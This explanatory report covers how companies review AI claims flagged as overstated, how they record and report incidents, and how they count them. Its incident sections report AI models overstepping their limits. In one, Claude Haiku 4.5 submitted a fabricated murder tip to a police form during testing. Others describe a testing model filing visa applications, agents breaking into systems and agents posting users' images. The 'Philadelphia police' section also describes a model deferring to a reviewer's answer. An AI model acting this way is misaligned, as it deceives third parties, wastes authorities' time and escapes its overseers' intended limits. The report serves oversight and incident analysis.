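*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes several tiers of checking. Cheap models sort messages by topic, mid-tier models look for discrepancies, and the strongest models assess the ambiguous or risky cases. People review only the cases that are still unresolved or have high stakes. The proposal is untested, but its reasoning is sound, because a mid-tier model that sends every flag straight to people will quickly overload them with false alarms.

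Suppose a mid-tier model checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are overstated. It catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, which makes 230 flags, only 40 of them correct. A stronger model then confirms 90% of the correct flags and dismisses 80% of the false ones. Reviewers get 74 cases instead of 230, and nearly half are real problems instead of about a sixth. But the stronger model also dismisses four real overstatements, so claims that could do serious harm should go to a person whatever it decides.

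A stronger model may make the same mistake as the model it is checking. One safeguard is to have the stronger model, or judge, write its own answer before it sees the original. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhou in which this reduced the judge's false positive rate to 1.2%. But on a task the judge could not solve, the method made results worse in both runs, because the judge rewarded answers that repeated its own error.

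*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends sending each problem to the simplest mechanism that can check it. Ordinary code can compare a quotation with its source, a strong model can compare a claim with a court judgment, and a pharmacist can assess a dose. Even a strong model can't supply a fact that only the user knows.

### An urgent health case

At ten in the evening, a man tells a consumer chatbot that his mother has just started methotrexate tablets for arthritis. She has taken one every day this week and now has mouth sores. He asks whether she should take tonight's tablet. The chatbot drafts this reply: "Mouth sores are a common side effect of methotrexate and nothing to worry about. She can take tonight's tablet." (This case and the legal one below are invented.)

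The reply is right that mouth sores are a common side effect, but the rest of it is dangerous. Patients take methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and people have died after taking it daily by mistake. Mouth sores can be an early sign of methotrexate poisoning.

A fixed rule flags the draft because it gives advice about a dose, so the chatbot withholds it. Withholding alone would leave the man with no answer while his mother decides what to do, so the chatbot immediately shows him a message that a pharmacist approved in advance for suspected overdoses. The message tells him that she should take no more tablets and that he should call a poison centre or the emergency services now. The chatbot doesn't ask about her age or kidneys first, because the advice would be the same whatever he replied.

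An on-call pharmacist opens the case three minutes later. She reads the conversation, the draft and the drug's official label, then rejects the draft and confirms the warning. She adds that his mother should have the packet with her when they call. The company can wait until morning to decide whether to record the case as an incident too.

### A routine legal case

An AI drafting tool at a law firm writes in a memo that "an employee suing over age discrimination must prove that age was the but-for cause", and cites *Gross*. The client is suing under both federal and state law. A detector flags the sentence for scope inflation. A stronger model then reads the opinion and confirms that *Gross* interprets only the federal age discrimination act.

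The flagged sentence stays marked in the draft, and the software blocks the memo from being sent until a lawyer clears it. An associate licensed in the client's state spends 15 minutes reviewing it. She narrows the sentence to the federal act and adds a cited sentence about the state's test. If the file hadn't recorded where the client worked, she would have had to ask.

| | Health case | Legal case |
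|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A pharmacist or doctor on call | A lawyer licensed in the client's state |
| Does the answer wait? | The draft waits, but the approved warning appears at once | Yes |
| Time limit | 5 minutes | 2 working days |
| If time runs out | The warning stands and the draft stays blocked | The memo stays blocked and the partner in charge gets an alert |
| Who settles a disagreement | A senior clinician, with the more cautious advice in force until then | The partner who signs the memo |

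In live consumer chat, users expect an answer within seconds and may act on it immediately, often with no expert to ask. A company with millions of users can't have a person check every flagged answer before it appears. Code and models have to handle most flags, and people can review only emergencies and a sample of the rest. If a later review finds an error, the company has to send the user a correction that identifies the incorrect claim.

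Professional drafting allows more time for review, and the user is often qualified to judge the claim. But a firm may then rely on whoever requested the draft to review it, and that person wants to finish the memo and may not check the source. A second professional should review high-stakes claims.

### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to be qualified to judge the specific claim. A lawyer from another state may not know the local test for age discrimination. An accountant can check a growth rate, but someone authorised to give investment advice needs to review a recommendation to buy. Someone trained in data protection can remove an unsupported claim about a person's religion, but a reviewer needs access to court records to match a person to a conviction. A claim about disability benefits may need both a doctor and a lawyer, each deciding one part.

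The case file should contain the claim in its original sentence, the evidence opened at the relevant passage, any messages that affect the answer, and the reason for the flag. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explaining an AI's decision doesn't consistently reduce this deference and can increase trust in wrong advice. Showing the passage is therefore more useful than showing the model's argument about it.

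Four verdicts cover most cases: release, release with changes, withhold, and "cannot tell". Reviewers may be reluctant to choose "cannot tell". Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), even though the advice was usually wrong. When rewarded for accuracy, participants consulted the AI less, withheld judgement somewhat more and answered more accurately. Paying reviewers per closed case would encourage the opposite. A "cannot tell" verdict should send the case to a more specialised reviewer.

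The verdict also has to control what happens to the output. Jarmak points out that a review can record a rejection and still leave the rejected action possible. In the legal case, the block on sending the memo prevents this.

### How often professionals catch wrong advice

Reviewers miss many errors, even after training in AI. In a 2025 randomised trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

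That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, but only the traffic-light signal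 could indicate which cases to doubt.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the first ten suggestions were all correct in order to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

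Experts can also make the opposite mistake. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. An expert reviewer might therefore dismiss a sound flag because she already believes the flagged claim.

These experiments measured diagnosis, which is harder than comparing a claim with a passage. Reviewers of flagged claims also know that something may be wrong, so they may well catch more errors. But the cost rule for choosing what to review needs a realistic estimate of the share of losses that review prevents. If a \$10 review prevents 45% of \$2,000 losses instead of 80%, the threshold for review rises from 0.625% to about 1.1%.

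### Whether to show the AI's verdict first

Showing reviewers an automatic scorer's verdict saves them effort. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists checked 225 AI answers about cancer treatment. Each file contained the patient's details, the guideline's answer, the AI's answer and the scorer's verdict, and the oncologists decided only whether that verdict was appropriate. This let them cover 69 types of cancer without being specialists in each.

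Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that letting a machine go first leads people to approve whatever it proposes. She prefers to have experts decide in advance what information matters, then use a model only to check whether an answer contains it.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of AI-generated product adverts, supports her concern. Reviewers who couldn't see the AI judge's findings marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. When reviewers could see the findings, a majority marked it as wrong in 58% of the same scenes. They accepted 75% of the findings, although only 46% were correct when checked against labels made without them. The comparison is rough because only two people worked without the findings, and one of them lost concentration, so part of the difference may come from errors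 they missed.

A trial with 70 American physicians found no such harm. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had some consult a customised GPT-4 before diagnosing a case and others only afterwards. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians without AI scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it afterwards.

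The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how often the AI is right. GPT-4 scored 87% on its own in the trial, so following it usually helped. In the advertising study, more than half of the judge's findings were wrong. A detector of rare overstatements is more like the advertising judge, since most of its flags are false alarms. Reviewers should therefore record a verdict from the claim, evidence and context before seeing the software's reason for the flag. They should then be allowed to revise it.

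Reviewers who aren't told why a claim was flagged still know that something flagged it. A company can mix in the unflagged claims from its random samples, so that reviewers can't assume every case contains an error. It should also avoid needlessly short time limits. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway from their own first assessment towards the AI's, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure.

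A model can also defer to its reviewer. Everett and colleagues saw signs that GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis followed the physician's answer when GPT-4 had access to that answer. A company that wants an independent second opinion from a model should leave the reviewer's verdict out of the prompt.

### Three review systems

All three systems below depend on human reviewers to catch the AI's errors, but no one has tested whether the reviewers do.

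*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) audited 56,198 public pages, whether people or AI had written them. Fixed rules and a cheap model selected pages for another model to read more closely, which produced 35,998 records of passages that might need review. A program then searched for each quoted passage on its page and failed to find 4,631 of them. The system queued 21,452 records for case review.

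The rules forbid publishing a claim about a page or an insurer based on a record alone. They require a quotation found on the page, its context, a check of official sources where relevant, a search for counterarguments and a documented human decision. Möller also guards against what he calls "double blindness", in which a page and the model reviewing it reflect the same outdated understanding of the law. Selected recent changes in law or medicine trigger a check of the source.

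The tests covered only the automated steps. On 182 flagged cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same label 75.8% of the time (kappa 0.53), which left 44 for a person to settle. Gemini 3.1 Pro examined 300 pages that the system had given low priority and found possible problems on 100. Möller had deliberately chosen riskier pages, so the share among all low-priority pages is probably lower, but a low priority clearly doesn't mean a page is free of problems. Nobody knows how many of the flags were right, because there were no human verdicts to compare them with.

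**Legal discovery.** Before a trial, each side has to hand over relevant documents but may withhold privileged ones, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. Releasing one by mistake can waive the privilege. Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, had a GPT-4o agent classify each document ten times and send it to a lawyer if the answers varied too much. They simulated this on a set of 5,000 synthetic documents:

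| Escalation threshold | Documents sent to a lawyer | Privileged documents wrongly cleared for release |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent decides everything) | 0% | 8.3% |
| 0.7 | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 47.9% | 1.7% |
| Lawyers review everything | 100% | 0.4% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that the 0.5 threshold saves 76% of lawyers' hours. They consider its risk comparable to that of full review, but it is eight times as high (3.2% versus 0.4%), a difference that would matter to a client whose privileged letter reached the other side. The threshold also can't catch a document that the agent misclassifies the same way all ten times.

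The lawyer sees the document, the agent's reasoning, the uncertainty score and the suggested classifications with confidence intervals. The file is fairly complete, but it includes the AI's view from the start. The effect of including it is unknown because Sinha and colleagues leave a study with real teams of lawyers to future work.

*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts lung cancer treatment plans with conditional steps, such as what to do if a scan shows that the cancer has spread. For 48 test scenarios, the researchers wrote 288 requirements that a good plan should meet, and three AI judges checked the plans against them.

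Two physicians independently reviewed 161 requirements. These included any that the judges had marked as failed, disagreed about or referred for clinical review, and any that concerned safety. A third physician then reviewed every safety requirement and every disputed one. The third physician could see the other two opinions, which saves time but means the third verdict is not independent.

In a separate exercise with no third physician, two physicians rated all 288 requirements without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. Each agreed with the AI judges' consensus on only 40% of the requirements. The physicians agreed with each other on 67%, so about 95 requirements would have gone to a third person. They agreed 94% of the time on whether a whole plan was complete. Reviewers can evidently agree that a plan needs work without agreeing on what is wrong with it, so a company should record disagreements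 about each claim, not just about the whole answer.

The study's largest experiment, with 250 physicians, tested whether the system's plans improved their own, not whether reviewers caught its mistakes.

### How far to rely on human review

The best argument for human review is that people can do things a model can't. A pharmacist can ring the patient, a lawyer can look up a paper file, and both are answerable for their decisions. They may also know things the model doesn't, such as a change in the law after its training. In Everett and colleagues' trial, however, GPT-4 alone scored slightly higher than the physicians who used it. When a model is better than its reviewers at a task, routine review may cause delay without improving accuracy.

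Workload is the most obvious objection. At ten minutes each, the 21,452 records in the German audit would take about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Checking AI drafts can also use up the time the drafts were meant to save. In the pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians edited nearly all of the AI-written replies they used, and time savings were inconsistent. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that a study at NYU found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which review and editing might offset. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth team analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the editing.

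People can get so used to errors that they stop treating them as warnings. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use AI to write up consultations, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant.

Reviewers also read private conversations. In the methotrexate case, the pharmacist needs the drug, the dose and the symptoms but not the family's names. Software can remove names and hide unrelated messages, and the company can log who opens each file. But hiding too much is risky, because a remark made ten messages earlier, such as "I'm pregnant", may make the advice dangerous. Reviewers therefore need a way to request more of the conversation and record why. Sending the claim to a stronger model instead doesn't remove the privacy problem if another company runs that model. Sinha and colleagues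 advise law firms to keep privileged documents on their own systems or use a service that lets no data out.

The evidence supports having people review a small number of serious claims and giving them time to read the source, but not treating their approval as proof that a claim is correct. A company can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch by adding claims with known errors to the queue, in a test copy that can't reach users. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their recall is about 60%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 36% to 81%.

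## Recording cases as incidents

After the methotrexate case, the company has to decide how to record it. Its pharmacist confirmed that the chatbot's draft was dangerous, but the man never saw the draft. Two companies with identical chatbots could report very different numbers of incidents if only one counts such cases, so terms such as "incident" need fixed meanings.

| Status | What the company knows | What it keeps |
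|---|---|---|
| Flag | A detector or a user doubts a claim. | An entry in the review queue |
| Confirmed overstatement | A qualified reviewer has found the claim stronger than its evidence. | A labelled example |
| Near miss | The confirmed claim could have done serious harm, but no harm has come to light. | An incident record |
| Incident with harm | The confirmed claim harmed someone, usually because a reader acted on it. | An incident record, and sometimes a report to a regulator |

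Most flagged transcripts turn out not to contain incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. A first scan, which looked only for signs of internet access such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. The rate was only one incident for every 2.3 million flags, partly because most internet access is harmless.

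### A decision rule

A company can sort its cases with four questions, asked in this order:

1. Has a qualified reviewer confirmed that the claim goes beyond its evidence? If not, the case remains a flag. If someone reports serious harm, however, the company should open a provisional record at once, because web pages and logs may disappear before the review is over.
2. How severe is it? If the claim harmed someone, the case is an incident with harm. If it harmed nobody but could have done serious harm to a single person, it is a near miss, even if a reviewer blocked it in time.
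3. How many people saw it? Small losses add up. A wrong statement about a \$20 fee could cost 500 readers \$10,000 between them, which makes it a near miss too.
4. Has it happened before? Three confirmed cases with the same cause in one month count as a near miss, however small each one is, because the fault will probably continue.

All other cases remain confirmed overstatements. The company has to define "serious" itself, for example as an injury that needs treatment, a total loss above \$1,000, or lasting damage to someone's reputation or legal rights. It should choose these limits before it looks at its cases, for the same reason it should set error limits before seeing test results.

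Four cases, all invented, come out differently:

| Case | Confirmed? | Severity, exposure and repetition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health: a chatbot drafts advice to take another methotrexate tablet after a week of daily doses. | Yes | Could have killed the patient; nobody outside the company saw it | Near miss |
| Law: a chatbot tells a dismissed employee that she has no age-discrimination case. She has one under her state's law but misses the deadline. | Yes | She lost a legal claim | Incident with harm |
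| Finance: a report infers from two years' figures that "revenue is growing 6.5% a year". | Yes | One analyst saw it and deleted it; first occurrence | Confirmed overstatement |
| Identity: a detector flags the statement that a regulator found that the dentist Anna Berg had overcharged patients. | No: the regulator's decision supports it, and the registration number is hers | Not needed | Flag, dismissed |

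If the sentence about revenue appeared in two more reports that month, it would count as a near miss under the fourth question. The methotrexate draft is worth recording even though the safeguard worked, because a similar draft could get through if the system failed to tag it as dosing advice.

### What a record should contain

An incident record has to let someone who wasn't there judge the case again. Here is one for the employee's case:

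| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact output | "You must prove that age was the but-for cause of your dismissal. You were also late twice, so you have no case." |
| Context | The user said that she was 58, worked in State A and had heard her manager call her "too old". |
| Model version | Assistant 4.1, instructions version 12, web search on |
| Dates | Output 9 March; complaint 20 May; review and correction 22 May |
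| Evidence available at the time | The system had read the opinion in *Gross*. State A's statute was public, but the search did not retrieve it. |
| Why the claim was overstated | Scope inflation: *Gross* covers only the federal act, and State A has an easier test. Strength inflation: a dismissal can have several but-for causes, so her lateness does not rule out a federal claim. |
| Who saw it | The user |
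| What she did | She says that she relied on the answer and did not file. The deadline for a state claim passed on 30 April. |
| Harm | Loss of a possible claim of unknown value |
| Correction | A message to the user advising her to see a lawyer about any remaining claim; a new fixed rule that sends every "you have no case" to a lawyer |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 17, an employment lawyer licensed in State A |
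| Status | Incident with harm |

An incident record has to quote the output word for word, since a paraphrase can drop the "may" or "must" on which the verdict depends. It also needs a date beside the model's name, because a model can change under the same name, as tests of Claude Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026 showed.

The company should save copies of the evidence as it stood when the model answered. Otherwise a reviewer may judge the answer by evidence that emerged later. If a well-supported answer later proves false, the company may still want to record the harm, but not as an overstatement.

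An incident record can also claim more than its evidence supports. For example, "The answer made her miss the deadline" is a causal claim, but the company has only the user's statement that she relied on the answer. The entry for harm should be "none" only when someone has checked. If nobody has asked the user, it should be "none found" or "unknown".

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

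On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects tips from the public for the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in and submitted the form about an unsolved homicide.

In a fake murder tip to police, Claude wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and named a street from the page. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions had told Claude never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Claude left the name and contact fields empty, which the form allowed.

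Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it. The interval between the two dates is 81 days, closer to three months.

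This was a near miss under the decision rule. The webpage contained nothing to support a sighting, so the claim was an unsupported addition. Nobody acted on it, but officers could have spent time on a false lead or questioned an innocent person who fitted the description. A spam label prevented that, but spam filters don't check whether a tip is true. A detector that reads only chat replies would have missed the tip, so companies also need to check what their models type into forms and emails.

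Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the tip with other unintended actions that had "minimal real-world impact" and confirms that the company notified every government agency involved. Anthropic had seen Claude submit forms wrongly in two public tests and in internal use, so the case also meets the test of repetition. As Slashdot reports, Anthropic stopped running some public tests, moved others offline and restricted several of its web tools. It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

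The police took the matter more seriously. In a statement quoted by Fortune, they stressed that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and called on technology companies to take every step needed to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Both views are reasonable, since Anthropic was describing what happened and the police what such a tip could do.

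### Removing personal data

The record of the employee's case should include her state, because the law depends on it, and her age, because the federal act protects workers aged 40 and over. It can leave out her name, her employer and her manager's name. Whoever removes the personal data should first mark the facts that made the claim wrong, then delete or generalize everything else. Her age could be recorded as "over 40" instead of "58" without affecting the verdict.

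The exact output is harder to record, since it may contain a name and an accusation. The company can keep the original in a restricted store, with a log of who opens it and a date for deletion, and make a second copy for everyday work. The working copy replaces each person's name with a label, such as "Person A", and uses the same label throughout so that the sentences still make sense. If an accusation is false, the company should also note this beside it in the working copy, or readers may believe it and add to the harm.

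Replacing names with labels doesn't make a record anonymous. "A 58-year-old dentist in a town of 4,000 people" probably identifies one person. Under the GDPR, data are still personal if someone can use additional information to link them to a person. Other publications can also reveal redacted details. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail for the same reason, but the Philadelphia police described their case publicly on the same day.

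### Grouping duplicates

A company should count reports, events and causes separately, because one fault can produce many outputs and one output can lead to many complaints and news articles. Ten complaints about one search summary are ten reports of one event. If ten people each receive the same wrong deadline, the company should record ten events with one cause, and each person needs a correction.

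The AI Incident Database, a public collection, groups news reports by the incident they describe. One entry, with three news reports, covers 53 instances in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to external hosts. The case could therefore count as one incident, three reports or 53 instances.

Software can suggest duplicates by comparing texts, but a person should confirm them. For one incident, the database lists a hack of Apple's Face ID, an unbalanced video game and biased sentiment analysis as textually similar. Readers are asked to flag unrelated matches, and the editors' own choices appear separately.

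Cause is often the hardest level to settle. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's testing models submitted 19 visa applications to the US State Department in August and one in May. The 19 may well share a cause, but someone would have to compare the instructions and tools in the May case with those in the August cases before grouping them together.

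### Where to report a case

Few overstated answers trigger a legal duty to report. The laws below cover particular products and serious outcomes. The framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is voluntary, as are the two databases. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI.

| Route | Would an overstated answer qualify? | Who reports | By when |
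|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | If it came from a high-risk system and led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The system's provider | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU medical-device rules | If the software is a medical device and its fault led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | The manufacturer | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline; 2 for a serious threat to public health |
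| US medical-device rules | If the software is a medical device and may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated | The manufacturer; hospitals also report deaths and serious injuries | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed; 10 working days for hospitals |
| OECD reporting framework | Yes, as an incident if it caused harm or as a hazard if it plausibly could | Anyone who adopts the framework | No deadline |
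| AI Incident Database | Yes, if it harmed or nearly harmed someone | Anyone | No deadline |
| Charlotin's database | Only if a court or tribunal has dealt with it in a decision | Charlotin, with tips from readers | No deadline |

The AI Act's reporting duty applies to high-risk systems, which usually excludes general-purpose chatbots. Hiring tools are high-risk, so a provider might have to report its tool's false statement that an applicant had a conviction if the statement led to unlawful treatment. The Act also covers indirect harm, such as harm caused through an employer's decision. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

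Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for consultation. Two months later it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers should check which date applies to their system before relying on the table.

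Unlike Article 73, the device rules cover some near misses. If the methotrexate chatbot were a medical device and had shown its draft to the man, its manufacturer would probably have to report the case even if his mother had skipped the tablet. But whether software is a device depends largely on the purpose its maker gives it, and makers of consumer chatbots generally don't offer them for diagnosis or treatment.

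The employee's lost claim would probably fall under none of these duties, although it did harm. It would also be missing from Charlotin's database unless a court decision mentioned the chatbot's answer. The AI Incident Database could accept it, and a company could record it using the framework the OECD published in February 2025, which has 29 criteria for describing a case, seven of them mandatory.

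Anthropic's disclosures led the US government to demand that AI companies report security incidents, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported on 9 October. The White House's Super Intelligence Force called notifying the government and fixing the problem "not optional", but Aydogan notes that its statement specified no penalties. A week later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force had begun work and was telling AI labs to report incidents. The demand concerns security, so an overstated answer about magnesium would not need to be reported under it.

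The legal deadlines in the table generally start when a company learns of a case, so a company that detects problems slowly can still meet them. A record needs the dates of the output, its discovery and the report, because without the output date, reviewers can't tell how long a user went uncorrected.

### Why counts are not rates

The number of incidents that a company records depends on how many claims its system makes and how hard the company looks, as well as on how often the claims do harm:

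$$\text{recorded incidents} = n \times h \times d,$$

where $n$ is the number of claims that people saw, $h$ is the share that did harm and $d$ is the share of harmful claims that the company discovered and recorded.

Suppose company A records 12 incidents among 2 million claims and discovers 60% of its cases. It had about 20 cases, or 10 per million claims. Company B records 4 incidents among 200,000 claims but discovers only 10% of its cases, so it had about 40, or 200 per million. Company B's rate is 20 times as high as company A's, though recording a third as many incidents makes it look safer.

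Anthropic's searches for break-ins show how much an incident rate depends on its denominator. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, or 21 per million. The second, broader search found four in 481 million transcripts, a rate more than 2,500 times lower. The rate fell because the second search included a vast number of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely, not because Claude had become safer. The first search had also missed an incident because it overlooked some tests that turned out to have internet access.

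Public databases have no denominator, and they differ in what they include. The OECD's automated monitor of AI news covers hazards as well as incidents. Its entry *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), for example, describes laboratory simulations in which no real-world harm occurred. Charlotin's database depends on judges noticing a problem and writing about it, so its count, like the growing count of filings with fabricated citations, can rise because courts check more carefully.

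A company can estimate how many of its own cases it misses by searching for them in two independent ways. Suppose users' complaints reveal 30 cases and an internal audit reveals 20, with 6 appearing in both. The complaints included 6 of the audit's 20 cases, or 30%. If they also included about 30% of all cases, the total is about 100. The two searches together found 44, so about 56 remain unknown. If both searches tend to find the same obvious cases, the true total is higher.

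### Improving detectors and thresholds

Recorded cases are useful first as tests. After each change to the model or the detector, the company can rerun them to see which ones the detector catches. Anthropic did this with a new tool for blocking unintended actions and reported, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, that the tool blocked every case described in the October post.

That is a sensible minimum, but developers who build a tool after studying a set of cases should expect it to catch those cases. Even a tool that misses a quarter of new, independent cases could catch ten out of ten in a test. The company also needs to include sound claims in the test, because otherwise a detector that flags everything will get a perfect score. It can write these claims by correcting the recorded outputs. For example, "Under the federal act, you must prove that age was a but-for cause" differs from the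 employee's answer by only a few words, and a good detector should not flag it.

Cases that share a cause should all go into either the training data or the test data. If copies of the same wrong deadline appear in both, the detector can score well by memorising it.

Records can also correct the losses in the cost rule, but they must first be adjusted, because they cover only people who acted on a claim and were harmed. The rule uses the average loss over all readers of overstated claims. The policy for four subjects assumed an average legal loss of \$500, which put the threshold for review at 5%. Suppose the company's records show that legal incidents cost people \$5,000 on average. If one reader in ten suffers that loss, the average over all readers is still \$500, and the threshold should stay at 5%. Using \$5,000 in the rule would lower the threshold to 0.5% and could give the lawyers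 more reviews than they can handle.
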